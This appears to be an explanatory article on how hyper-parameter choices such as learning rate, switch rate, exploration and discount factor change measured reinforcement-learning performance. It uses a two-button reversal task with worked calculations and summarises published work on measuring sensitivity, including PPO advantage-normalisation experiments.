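# Hyper-parameter sensitivity in reinforcement learning: how tuning changes measured performance and how to report it

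## What a reinforcement-learning score depends on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers have used it to play board games and video games, control robots and train language models. Before learning starts, someone has to choose values for the hyper-parameters, which are quantities that govern the learning, such as how strongly each new experience changes what the program has learned so far. A complete set of these values is a setting.

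Researchers usually judge a learning method by its score on a standard task, but that score also depends on the method's hyper-parameter settings. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a small change in one hyper-parameter can change performance drastically, and that different tasks call for very different settings. A low score may therefore mean that the method is bad at the task, or that somebody picked a bad learning rate.

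### A task with two buttons

Reversal learning, a small task from psychology, contains almost everything this section needs. *Sensorimotor features of a reversal learning task bias decision behavior* (2026) describes a version in which a person repeatedly chooses between two options. One gives a point 70% of the time and the other 30% of the time. After at least 15 trials, each further trial has a 20% chance of swapping the odds. Nobody tells the participants about the odds or the reversals. Mice do a similar task with two water spouts, only one of which gives water at any time. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) counts the task among the standard protocols of behavioural neuroscience.

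A program can take the participant's place, with two buttons as the options. The program is the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment, or task. Pressing a button is an action, and a point earned is the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into its next action. A session of, say, 100 presses is an episode, and its total reward is the return. During training, the agent changes its policy in response to rewards. Evaluation measures how much reward the policy earns.

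A simple agent for this task keeps an estimate Q of what each button pays. After each press it moves the estimate for that button towards the reward r it has just received:

Q ← Q + α (r − Q)

Here α is the learning rate. If the estimate is 0.5 and the press earns a point, a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate to 0.55 and a learning rate of 0.9 moves it to 0.95. The agent then mostly presses the button with the higher estimate. It should also press the other one now and then, which is called exploration, because otherwise it may never find out that the other button has become the better one.

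An agent that presses at random earns half a point per press on average, or 50 points per episode, which is chance level. An agent that always knew the better button would average 70, so any improvement from learning must fall between these two scores. An agent that always presses the left button also averages 50, provided the better side is random at the start. A chance-level score therefore doesn't show whether an agent acts at random or always presses the same button.

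In tasks where actions have lasting consequences, the return usually includes a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86, and after 17 steps it is worth 0.84. With γ = 0 the agent cares only about the next reward. With γ = 1 the return is the plain total.

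The discount factor can be part of the task or part of the agent. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many algorithms discount internally even when the task does not. In that case the discount factor is another hyper-parameter, and the score should be the undiscounted return.

### An algorithm is not yet an agent

Q-learning is an algorithm from 1989 that estimates the value of each action in each situation and picks the best. PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, is a widely used algorithm from 2017 that adjusts the policy directly. Neither can run until someone has chosen a learning rate and everything else the algorithm leaves open, so a score reported for "Q-learning" or "PPO" is strictly a score for the algorithm combined with those choices.

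Patterson and colleagues compare an algorithm with free hyper-parameters to a species, *Rattus norvegicus*. Once every hyper-parameter has a value, the algorithm is like a particular subspecies, the common lab rat. Each training run produces one individual animal, and individuals differ. Patterson and colleagues use "agent" only for the individual, while Adkins and colleagues use it for the algorithm together with its hyper-parameter setting. The second usage is more convenient for discussing tuning, because the agent is then what the experimenter chose and a run is one training of that agent.

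Adkins and colleagues write the performance of a run as a function of four arguments. In words rather than their Greek letters:

p(algorithm, task, setting, seed)

The algorithm contributes the learning rule, meaning what the agent estimates and how it updates the estimates.

The task determines the rewards, and therefore the scale of the score. In the simulated-robot experiments of Adkins and colleagues, PPO averaged a return of about 2,312 on Halfcheetah and about 33 on Swimmer. Because the two tasks have different reward scales, these returns don't show which one PPO handled better. The task also includes seemingly minor details, such as when an episode is cut off. In Mountain Car, an agent has to get an underpowered car up a hill. Early versions let it try without a time limit, but a later version cut every episode off after 200 steps. When Patterson and colleagues ran one algorithm under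 different cutoffs, the short ones made it look much better and much more consistent.

The score depends on the setting, meaning the values of the hyper-parameters, and a setting's effect varies by task. Of the 625 PPO settings that Adkins and colleagues tried on Halfcheetah, one ranked near the top there but did poorly on Swimmer.

The seed is the number that fixes the random draws of a run, including the initial weights of a neural network, the exploratory actions, and the noise in the task. Two runs that differ only in the seed can get quite different scores, so experimenters average the scores over several seeds. We write p̂(algorithm, task, setting) for that average.

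### What goes into a setting

Six hyper-parameters will come up repeatedly. No single algorithm has to have all of them.

| Hyper-parameter | What it does | In the two-button task |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Sets how far each new experience moves the agent's estimates or network weights | At 0.1, a paying press moves an estimate of 0.5 to 0.55 |
| Discount factor | Sets how much later rewards count | Makes no difference, since a press does not change what the next one can earn |
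| Exploration rate | Sets how often the agent acts at random instead of taking the action it rates highest | At 0.1, the agent presses the lower-rated button 5% of the time |
| Batch size | Sets how many experiences go into each update | At 20, each update draws on 20 presses |
| Clip range | In PPO, limits how far an update can usefully shift the policy | At 0.2, an update gains nothing by raising the chance of a left press from 50% to above 60% |
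| Switch rate | Sets how often the agent assumes the hidden rule changes | At 0.05, the agent assumes a reversal about once in 20 presses |

The 5% in the exploration row is half of 10% because a random press lands on the higher-rated button half the time.

Hyper-parameter names are not used consistently across the field. *RL Hyperparameters*, a training guide from the AI company Thinking Machines, defines batch size as the number of distinct problems used for training and group size as the number of attempts the model makes at each. It calls the learning rate the most critical choice.

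The switch rate in the table is the agent's assumption about how often the rule changes, which may differ from how often it actually changes in the task. In the switching task of *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits* (2021), the best option changes with a fixed probability on every trial. Psychologists also call this probability the hazard rate, so a hazard rate of 0.1 means a 10% chance of change. Players of a slot-machine game reproduced in *Centaur* (2024) are given the hazard rate. An agent in the two-button task is not, so its designer has to either supply a value, which may be wrong, or have the agent learn one.

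The other meaning of switch rate is how often the agent changes its own behaviour. In *When should agents explore?*, Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021) asked how often agents should alternate between modes such as exploring and collecting reward. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) has a hyper-parameter of this kind, the probability at each exploratory step that the agent switches to seeking reward. An agent could have both kinds of switch rate, and changing one would not change the other.

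The number of hyper-parameters in reinforcement-learning algorithms has grown considerably. Adkins and colleagues counted three for Q-learning: learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor. DQN, which replaced Q-learning's table of values with a neural network and learned to play Atari games, has 16. Rainbow, which combined DQN with several later improvements, has 25. Four of the additional nine came from a scheme for choosing which past experiences to learn from again, and five from the other improvements. PPO has 24. DreamerV3, a 2023 algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains inside it, has 41.

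These counts leave out design choices for the neural network, such as the number of layers, which Patterson and colleagues regard as hyper-parameters. The counts also involve some judgement, because Adkins and colleagues worked from tables in the original papers where those existed and otherwise from the documentation of popular code, but the growth is too large for that to matter much. Not every new algorithm has more hyper-parameters than earlier ones. SAC, from 2018, has 22, two fewer than PPO.

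The number of possible settings grows exponentially with the number of hyper-parameters being searched. With five candidate values for each hyper-parameter, Q-learning's three give 125 settings, while DQN's 16 give about 150 billion, which nobody searches in full. Adkins and colleagues got their 625 PPO settings by using five values for each of four hyper-parameters and leaving the other twenty unchanged.

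### Untuned and tuned scores

Most people who run someone else's algorithm start with the default setting, the values that came with the code or that an earlier paper used. The resulting score is the untuned score, p̂(algorithm, task, default setting). If they then search for a better setting on the same task, the score of the best one they find is a tuned score, p̂(algorithm, task, best setting found). There may be a better setting that the search never tried.

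Default settings were usually tuned for a different task. Patterson and colleagues use Lunar Lander, in which an agent has to land a spacecraft gently, to show how this can distort a comparison. They imagine a researcher who proposes a new algorithm, "DeepQ", and compares it with a freely available DQN whose defaults suited some other task. DeepQ performs much better. Then they retune DQN for Lunar Lander, and its performance improves so much that the apparent advance disappears. Both DQN results come from the same algorithm on the same task, and averaging over more seeds would not have exposed the problem.

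Chance level provides a baseline for both kinds of score. Patterson and colleagues describe a program for the card game hearts that did well against people and against the best search program. A reviewer complained that these results were impossible to judge without a random player for comparison. Adding one showed that both programs were very strong. A random player takes little compute to run, and without it a reader who sees an agent score 50 on an unfamiliar task cannot know whether the agent has learned anything.

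### Final performance and average performance

The value of p also depends on when performance is measured. Final performance is measured at the end of training, while average performance covers all of training, including the early part before the agent has learned anything. Adkins and colleagues use the average, which they call the area under the learning curve.

An agent's return at the end of training can be close to its average return over the whole run. Patterson and colleagues trained an agent in a small maze with a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.99. By the end, it reached the goal in 15 to 17 steps, for a return between 0.84 and 0.86. Its average return over the whole run was only slightly lower, at 0.827, because the run continued long after the agent had learned the route.

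Final performance and average performance over training can also rank two settings in opposite orders. Suppose one setting of a two-button agent earns 60 points per episode almost from the start and never improves, while another earns 50 for the first three quarters of training and then rises to 63. The second setting has the better final performance, but it averages about 53, compared with about 60 for the first. A search would therefore choose the second setting if it selected by final performance and the first if it selected by the average.

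The right measure depends on how the agent will be used. If it learns while in use and its mistakes do harm, average performance during learning is a suitable measure because it includes those mistakes. If it trains in a simulator and only the final policy is deployed, final performance matters more. Theorists make the same distinction with regret, the gap between the reward an agent earns and the best it could have earned. Murphy distinguishes regret at the last step from total regret over all steps.

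Agents do not improve steadily, and with some settings learning collapses in the middle or near the end of a run. If it collapses just before final performance is measured, a run that had gone well for most of its length can score terribly. When Adkins and colleagues repeated their analysis with the reward from the last 1,000 steps, they found the results noisy and hard to interpret.

Experimenters can report the rewards an agent earns during training, or they can pause training, run the current policy for a few separate episodes and report those returns. A two-button agent with an exploration rate of 0.1 loses about two points per episode to random presses, even when it rates the buttons correctly. A separate evaluation with exploration switched off would raise its score by about two points per episode without changing what the agent has learned.

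### Which of the four is to blame?

Suppose an agent trains on the two-button task and finishes with 51 points, one above chance. The low score could have several causes. The algorithm may be unable to follow a rule that changes. The task may be too hard for any agent because the rule reverses before there is enough evidence to detect the previous reversal. The hyper-parameters may be badly set, for example with a learning rate so low that the agent's estimates haven't recovered from one reversal when the next arrives. Or the agent may usually do well, and this random seed was unlucky.

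The score of 51 could have any of these explanations, and each calls for a different response: a new algorithm, an easier task, a search for a better setting, or more runs. Papers often name the algorithm and the task alongside a headline result but leave the setting and the seeds to an appendix, so readers may blame the algorithm. Whether that is fair depends on how much the score would change with a different setting or seed.

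## Why a small change in one setting can turn failure into success

A simplified version of the two-button task makes it possible to calculate exactly how an agent's score depends on one hyper-parameter. One button always gives a reward, the other never does, and they swap every 100 trials. The agent can tell from each outcome which button was right, even when it pressed the wrong one. It always presses the button it rates higher and never explores. The accuracies for this example are original calculations from the formulas shown, not published measurements, and describe the agent's long-run behaviour after many swaps.

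### The learning rate

The agent keeps a single preference D, which is positive when it favours the left button. After each trial it updates

D ← D + α(x − D)

where x is 1 if left was the paying button and −1 if right was. This is the update rule from the previous section applied to both buttons at once, with D as the difference between the two estimates.

Suppose a block in which left pays ends with D = A. The buttons swap, and the target for D becomes −1, at a distance of 1 + A. Each trial multiplies the remaining distance by q = 1 − α. The agent presses the wrong button until D crosses zero, so after k trials of the new block it is still wrong if

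(1 + A)qᵏ > 1

By the end of the new block, D has reached −A, the mirror image of where it started. That condition determines A:

A = (1 − q¹⁰⁰) / (1 + q¹⁰⁰)

| Learning rate α | Strength of preference at the end of a block (A) | Errors per 100 trials | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 49 | 51% |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 38 | 62% |
| 0.03 | 0.91 | 22 | 78% |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 7 | 93% |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 2 | 98% |

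At a learning rate of 0.001, the agent spends the first half of every block undoing what it learned in the previous one. It uses the same learning rule and receives the same feedback as the agent that scores 98%. Accuracy rises smoothly between learning rates of 0.001 and 0.3, but someone who tried only those two values would see it jump from near chance to nearly perfect.

Any learning rate above 0.5 gives one error per block, or 99% correct choices, which is the best an agent can do without counting trials. Such an agent repeats a rewarded choice and switches after an unrewarded one. In *Mixtures of strategies underlie rodent behavior during reversal learning*, Le, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) calculated that this strategy would score 93–96% in a similar task with blocks of 15 to 25 trials. Their mice reached only 62% after 30 days, because they switched too slowly and kept returning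 to the side that was no longer rewarded.

A very high learning rate works here only because the feedback always identifies the better button. In the 70/30 version of the task, an agent with a learning rate of 1 would choose based only on its latest outcome, which points to the wrong button 30% of the time. Between reversals, it would earn about 58 points per 100 presses, compared with 70 for an agent that knew which button was better. An agent with a lower learning rate averages over more outcomes but takes longer to detect a reversal.

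An agent can also vary its learning rate. *Flexible learning in complex worlds* describes a simulation with the same 100-trial phases. Flexible learning rates rose sharply after each change in rewards, and agents that had them got better over successive reversals.

### The switch rate

Now give the agent a different algorithm. It keeps the odds that left is the paying button and treats each outcome as 90% reliable, although the feedback is in fact always truthful. An outcome that points to left multiplies the odds by 9, and an outcome that points to right divides them by 9. Call the result P. Before the next trial, the agent allows for the possibility that the buttons have just swapped. If it assumes that this happens with probability h, the next odds are

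(P(1 − h) + h) / (Ph + 1 − h)

This h is the switch rate. The true rate is one swap per 100 trials, or 0.01.

| Assumed switch rate h | Errors per 100 trials | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 100 in alternate blocks | about 50% |
| 0.000001 | 7 | 93% |
| 0.001 | 4 | 96% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 99% |
| 0.5 | half, by guessing | 50% |

With h = 0, the agent assumes that the paying button never changes, so it never discounts old evidence. If left pays first, its odds in favour of left reach 9¹⁰⁰ by the end of the block. When right starts to pay, the agent needs 100 contrary outcomes to cancel that evidence, and by then the buttons are about to swap back. It therefore presses left in nearly every trial, like the agent in the previous section that always presses left and scores 50.

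With h = 0.001, the odds can never exceed 999, because the agent always allows a one-in-a-thousand chance that the buttons have just swapped. In practice they settle at about 888. After a swap they fall to 90, 9.9, 1.1 and then 0.12, so the agent makes four errors and recovers. The limit on the odds is roughly 1/h, and each contrary outcome divides the odds by about 9, so making h nine times smaller adds only about one error per block. The exact value of h therefore hardly matters as long as it isn't zero, and even a switch rate of one in a million, far below the true rate, gives 93%.

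At h = 0.5 the formula gives even odds whatever has happened, so the agent guesses. Accuracy again falls abruptly, from 99% at 0.49 to 50% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.51, where the agent expects a swap after every trial. At 0.49 the odds favour the correct button by only about 1.03 to 1, but that is enough for an agent that always presses the button it rates higher. If it instead pressed each button with the probability it assigned to that button, it would score only about 51% at 0.49, and accuracy would not drop abruptly.

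### Evidence in a changing environment

The formula for the switch rate comes from what psychologists call a normative model, meaning one that describes the best possible way to use the evidence. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derived the version that people in the field often use. It works with the logarithm of the odds, L, so that evidence adds instead of multiplying:

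Lₙ = ψ(Lₙ₋₁, H) + LLRₙ

LLRₙ is the strength of the newest piece of evidence, and ψ is the old belief after allowing for a possible change:

ψ(L, H) = L + log[(1 − H)/H + e⁻ᴸ] − log[(1 − H)/H + eᴸ]

H is the hazard rate the observer assumes. ψ is the same update as in the two-button example, written in log odds instead of odds. At H = 0, the model adds up all evidence without loss, which is ideal if nothing ever changes. At H = 0.5, it uses only the latest piece of evidence. In between, it shrinks a weak belief by a fraction and caps a strong one at log[(1 − H)/H].

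Lowering H makes judgements steadier while the source is stable but delays the detection of changes. Glaze and colleagues found that this trade-off becomes less severe as the evidence gets stronger. The two-button example has very strong evidence, so many values of h work well.

People seem to adjust their hazard rates. In one experiment, participants judged which of two triangles was producing a series of stars. The true hazard rate, or rate of change, varied between blocks from 0.05 to 0.95, and participants weren't told what it was. The rates that best explained their choices correlated with the true rates at 0.72, although the adjustment was imperfect.

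A designer who knows a task's typical block length can use it to set the agent's switch rate. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated an agent that had to infer which of two states was currently the better source of reward. They set the agent's assumed probability of a switch to the inverse of the mean block length, which would be 0.01 in the two-button example.

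The problem with h = 0 also appears when agents learn something more complicated than the value of a button. In *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016), an agent moved through an environment that occasionally switched between two versions. A Bayesian learner that did not account for switches learned a weighted average of the two versions and adapted poorly after each switch.

*Performance of normative and approximate evidence accumulation on the dynamic clicks task* (Radillo, Veliz-Cuba and colleagues, 2019) includes a sweep of the assumed hazard rate, and the effect looks much smaller than in the two-button table. In the task, an observer hears clicks on the left and right and has to say which side is currently clicking faster, while the faster side changes at random. The paper compares the ideal observer, whose belief y fades at the rate 2h sinh(y), with a simpler one whose belief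 fades at the rate γy. With the best value of γ, the simpler observer was almost as accurate as the ideal one.

Varying h and γ around their best values affected the two algorithms differently when the evidence was strong. The ideal algorithm stayed accurate over a broad range of assumed hazard rates (h), while the simpler one needed γ to be finely tuned. The ideal algorithm's sinh term erases extreme beliefs very quickly, so it can still change its answer when h is wrong. Neither parameter mattered much when the evidence was weak, because both algorithms did badly anyway, or when a single click was enough to decide. Sensitivity to a hyper-parameter therefore depends on the algorithm and the difficulty of the task.

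The best value for a setting can also change with the task. Radillo and colleagues tuned the simpler observer for click rates of 2 and 8.5 per second, then tested it at 12 and 53 per second with the same hazard rate. Its accuracy was 5% below that of the ideal observer, which needed no retuning.

*AEL* (2026) reports results for a related hyper-parameter, the number of episodes between an agent's slower updates, in a simulated task whose rules occasionally change. Intervals of 7 to 25 episodes gave results within 3 percentage points of each other. At 40 episodes, performance fell because the updates came too rarely to follow the changes. These published curves are flat over a wide range and decline beyond it. The drop to chance in the two-button example comes from the extreme values, 0 and 0.5, but a designer might still choose them by assuming that the rule never changes.

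### Learning rates that overshoot

The learning rate in the two-button example can be as high as 1 without harm, but neural networks have a limit above which learning breaks down. Consider a network with a single weight w, which predicts the reward as w times an input of 10. The usual update is

w ← w + α × (reward − prediction) × 10

A change in w changes the prediction by ten times as much, so each update multiplies the prediction error by 1 − 100α. With α = 0.01, one update removes the error entirely. With α = 0.019, the factor is −0.9, so the prediction overshoots, but the error shrinks by 10% each time and soon becomes negligible. With α = 0.021, the factor is −1.1, and after 100 updates the error is almost 14,000 times as large as at the start.

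Performance collapses when the learning rate is above the limit, but declines only gradually as the rate drops below it, because a lower rate only slows learning. In a real network, the limit depends on the inputs and the weights and can change during training, so a learning rate that works at first may later become too high.

In reinforcement learning, the agent's policy determines which experiences it collects, so a bad update can worsen both the policy and the data used for later updates. PPO's clip range is one attempt to prevent this. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that the learning rate was the most influential hyper-parameter for every algorithm it tested on Atari games, but not for every algorithm on simulated robots and other continuous-control tasks.

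### Rewards that the agent never finds

An agent can't learn from a reward it has never received. Suppose that pressing the lower-rated button five times in a row at the start of an episode earns a large prize, and nothing else hints at it. With an exploration rate ε, each press goes to the lower-rated button with probability ε/2, so the agent finds the prize in a given episode with probability (ε/2)⁵. Over 10,000 episodes, its chance of finding the prize at least once is:

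| Exploration rate | Chance of ever finding the prize |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 53% |
| 0.4 | 96% |

The fifth power makes the curve steep, and a longer sequence would make it steeper. Near the threshold, some runs would find the prize and others with the same setting would not. Too much exploration, by contrast, lowers performance gradually. Once the agent has learned which button to press, an exploration rate of 0.4 still sends 20% of its presses to the wrong one, and this share grows in proportion to the exploration rate.

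The best amount of exploration also depends on how long the agent can search. *Computations of the slice genus and the unknotting number of links* (2026) used a trained policy mixed with random moves to simplify mathematical knots and links. With a search budget of 200 units per link, accuracy was flat at low mixing rates and dropped at higher ones. With 800 units, accuracy instead rose with the mixing rate in the ten retested configurations, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.90. A longer search presumably gives random moves more time to help.

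Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Adapting Behaviour for Learning Progress*, tested several kinds of exploration, including random actions, repeated actions and optimism about uncertain rewards, on 15 Atari games. The best fixed exploration setting differed from game to game. Choosing it from the first 10% of a run often led to much worse final performance, because different exploration helped later in training.

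### Commitment to one behaviour

An agent can also settle on a behaviour before it has tried the alternatives properly. This happens with the 70/30 buttons if the agent keeps a separate estimate for each button, starts both at 0, uses a learning rate below 1 and never explores. Once one button gives a reward, its estimate rises above 0 and can never fall all the way back. The agent therefore never presses the other button again, and that button's estimate stays at 0. Over many reversals, the agent scores at chance level. Starting both estimates at 1 would make it try both buttons, because each unrewarded press lowers the estimate for the button pressed.

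Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this in small language models that play text puzzles. The models first learned from millions of recorded games and then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for solving the puzzle. A key usually opens a locked chest, but it fails 20% of the time by chance. In 5% of games in the main experiments, the lock had changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, would work. After the key fails twice, the probability that the lock has changed is 57%, so the hammer is the better choice.

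When the recorded games included the hammer often enough, reinforcement learning raised the probability of switching to the hammer after two failures from 56% to 77%, even though most of the rewarded games had used the key. But none of 90 runs learned to switch when the recorded games included the switch in at most one of 232 such decisions. Training kept rewarding the key, and the small probability of trying the hammer fell by a further quarter to a half.

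Between these extremes, a single hyper-parameter could decide the outcome. The algorithm, GRPO, has the model make a group of attempts at the same puzzle and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues kept the total at 102,400 attempts and changed only the size of the groups:

| Attempts per group | Runs that learned to switch |
|---|---|
| 4 | 9 of 10 |
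| 16 | 9 of 10 |
| 64 | 3 of 10 |
| 256 | 1 of 10 |

This happens because the model learns to use the hammer from a group only if at least one attempt uses it and wins, and further winners in the same group add little. With groups of 256, a run has room for only 400 puzzles. About 20 of those have a changed lock, so at most about 20 groups can teach the model to switch, but a run needs about 35 successful groups for an even chance of learning it. With groups of 4, a run has room for 25,600 puzzles, about 1,280 of them with a changed lock. When the experimenters showed the same 400 puzzles eight times each, all ten runs with groups of 256 succeeded.

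Lowering the learning rate also meant a run needed two to three times as many successful groups for the same chance of learning the switch. On the fitted curve, a run's chance would fall from one in two to between one in eight and one in five.

Patel, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain mathematically in *RL Perceptron* how such thresholds can arise. Their agent is a simple neural network that makes a series of two-way choices and receives a reward only at the end. In one example it has to get all 12 choices right, which happens by chance once in 4,096 episodes, so there is little visible progress at first. They also found that the problem is easy for some ranges of learning rates and what they call "hybrid-hard" for others.

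### Discounting that is too short

With a low discount factor γ, an agent may never choose a reward that takes time to reach. Suppose it can take 1 point now and end the episode, or wait ten steps for 2 points. It should wait if 2γ¹⁰ exceeds 1. At γ = 0.94, the later reward is worth 1.08 points to the agent, so it waits and earns 2. At γ = 0.93, the later reward is worth 0.97 points, so the agent takes the 1 point and scores half as much.

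This jump occurs because the task contains a single decision. In a task with many such decisions and a different delay for each, lowering the discount factor γ would change the agent's choices one at a time, and the total score would decline more gradually. A low discount factor does no harm if feedback is immediate. *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules* (2023) used a discount factor of 0.001 for a game in which every move immediately shows whether it obeyed the hidden rule.

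### Pass/fail scores

All-or-nothing scoring can make a gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose an agent has to make 12 independent choices, and an episode counts as a success only if all 12 are right. An agent that gets each choice right with 80% probability succeeds in 7% of episodes. At 90% it succeeds in 28%, at 95% in 54%, and at 99% in 89%. A change in one setting that raises the accuracy of single choices from 80% to 99% therefore raises the success rate from 7% to 89%.

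A fixed threshold has a similar effect. *A microsimulation model of behaviour change calibrated to reversal learning data* (2024) uses an earlier experiment's criterion that a learner has mastered a choice between two options once it succeeds 80% of the time. By that standard, the two-button agent fails at a learning rate of 0.03, where its accuracy is 78%, and passes at 0.1.

If the all-or-nothing rule applies only to the evaluation, reporting the share of correct choices shows the gradual improvement that the rule hides. If the rule also determines the reward during training, the jump in performance can be real, because an agent that gets 11 of 12 choices right receives no more reward than one that gets none right.

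Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also used cutoffs in their puzzle experiments. They counted a rule, such as the one for the chest, as learned if the probability of switching rose by more than 5 percentage points. They counted a run as successful if it learned more than half of the nine rules. The cutoff for success probably did not create the divide between successful and failed runs, because very few runs were near it. Of 210 runs, 138 learned no rule, 53 learned all nine, and 19 fell in between.

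## How sensitivity is measured

### Sensitivity curves

The tables for the two-button agent list its accuracy at five learning rates and six switch rates. Plotting either table gives a sensitivity curve, with the hyper-parameter on the horizontal axis and performance, averaged over runs, on the vertical axis. A curve with ten hyper-parameter values and 30 runs per value requires 300 runs.

A flat curve over a wide range means almost any value in that range will do. If performance changes a lot within a narrow range, a good value will be hard to find, especially on a new task. But the shape of the curve also depends on which values the experimenter tested. With switch rates of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, the two-button agent scores 50%, 99% and 50%, so it looks extremely sensitive. With 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, it scores 96%, 98% and 99%, so it looks insensitive. Patterson and colleagues warn that a sharp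 peak may only mean that the range was too wide or the values too far apart, and they recommend testing more values around the peak.

A range can also be too narrow. Learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.03 give the two-button agent accuracies of 51%, 62% and 78%. The best value is at the edge of the range, so a better one may lie beyond it. In this case, a learning rate of 0.3 gives 98%.

The best hyper-parameter value also depends on which summary of performance the vertical axis shows. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, ran DQN on Cartpole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Of four learning rates, 2⁻⁹ had the highest average performance, 2⁻¹⁰ performed best in its good runs, and 2⁻⁷ was the safest for avoiding very bad runs.

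They also plotted DQN's sensitivity curves for several tasks. On Acrobot, Cartpole and Mountain Car, a wide range of learning rates worked, and the good ranges overlapped. Someone who tested only these three tasks might conclude that DQN hardly needs tuning. Puddle World also had a wide range of good learning rates, but it barely overlapped with Cartpole's. An algorithm can therefore be sensitive across tasks, with few settings that work well on all of them, even if it is easy to tune for each one.

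### Too many curves

A sensitivity curve for one hyper-parameter keeps all the others fixed, and its shape may depend on their values. For example, the best learning rate for a small batch size may be a poor one for a large batch. The PPO grid of Adkins and colleagues has five values for each of four hyper-parameters, so each hyper-parameter has 125 curves per task, one for each combination of the other three. That makes 500 curves per task, or 2,500 across the study's five tasks, and there is no standard way to combine them into one result.

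As an alternative, Jordan and colleagues proposed in 2020 to draw all the hyper-parameters at random and measure how much performance varies. This covers the whole space, though thinly, and the result depends on the distribution the values are drawn from. If learning rates are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, for example, 90% of them will be above 0.1. Adkins and colleagues also object that practitioners don't tune their algorithms this way.

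### The gain from tuning for each task

Adkins and colleagues define sensitivity as the performance an algorithm loses when it has to use the same setting for every task. To average over tasks with different reward scales, they first convert each setting's average performance p̂ on a task to a normalised score:

normalised score = (p̂ − p₅) / (p₉₅ − p₅)

Here p₅ and p₉₅ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of all the performances observed on that task. If these were 100 and 2,100, a performance of 1,100 would get a normalised score of 0.5. The best settings can score slightly above 1, and the worst slightly below 0. Using the minimum and maximum instead would keep every score between 0 and 1, but these extremes vary more from one experiment to the next.

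The sensitivity of an algorithm is then

(average over tasks of the best score on each task) − (best average score of any single setting)

Suppose an algorithm has three possible settings and there are two tasks:

| Setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.575 |

When tuned for each task, the algorithm uses setting A on the first and setting C on the second, for an average of (0.9 + 0.95)/2 = 0.925. The best single setting across both tasks is B, with an average of 0.65, although B is not the best for either task. The sensitivity is the difference between these averages, 0.925 − 0.65 = 0.275.

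A sensitivity of zero is not necessarily a good sign. An algorithm that scores 0.1 with every setting on every task has zero sensitivity, because tuning cannot raise its score. Sensitivity is also zero if one setting is best on every task, even if all the others fail, and it is always zero when there is only one task.

Adkins and colleagues plot an algorithm's sensitivity against its score with per-task tuning, and look at how a modification moves the algorithm on this plot. The tuned score minus the sensitivity is the score of the best single setting across all tasks. If a modification raises the tuned score by more than it raises sensitivity, the score of the best single setting rises too. If both rise but sensitivity rises more, people who retune the algorithm for every task get a higher score, while people who use one setting throughout get a lower one.

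### Does normalisation make PPO easier to tune?

Adkins and colleagues used their measure to test a common belief about PPO. PPO trains two neural networks, an actor that chooses the actions and a critic that predicts future reward. The actor learns from the advantage, which is an estimate of how much better an action was than the policy's usual behaviour in the same situation. Advantages are large in tasks with large rewards, so a learning rate that suits one task may be wrong for another. Rescaling the advantages to a standard range, called advantage normalisation, should therefore make it easier to find a setting that works everywhere. (This rescaling changes how the agent learns, unlike the normalised scores above, which only change how experimenters compare results.)

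The experiment compared plain PPO with six variants. Three normalised the advantages, two rescaled the agent's observations, and one compressed the values the critic learns to predict. The grid covered the actor's learning rate, the critic's learning rate, a bonus for acting randomly, and λ, which controls how much the agent relies on observed rewards rather than the critic's predictions. Each algorithm had 625 settings, with 200 runs per setting on each of five tasks from Brax, a physics simulator. The runs, over 4.3 million in total, took about 4.5 years of GPU time.

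No PPO variant both raised performance and lowered sensitivity. All three kinds of advantage normalisation raised both the tuned score and sensitivity. The most common kind, which standardises the advantages within each batch, raised the score by more than the sensitivity, so it also helps people who use one setting for all tasks. The other two, which come from DreamerV3, raised sensitivity by more than the score. They help someone who tunes PPO on each task, but their best single setting did worse than plain PPO's.

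The results for the other variants were less clear. Rescaling the observations may have reduced sensitivity slightly, but the uncertainty was too large to tell. Compressing the critic's targets lowered performance and may have raised sensitivity. But compression is meant for tasks with very different reward sizes, and Adkins and colleagues note that their five tasks may not have differed enough for it to help.

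### How many hyper-parameters need tuning

Two algorithms can have the same sensitivity even if one needs a new learning rate for each task and the other needs new values for a dozen interacting hyper-parameters. Adkins and colleagues therefore define a second measure, effective hyper-parameter dimensionality. This is the smallest number of hyper-parameters that must be tuned for each task to reach 95% of the score from tuning all of them, while the rest keep their values from the best single setting.

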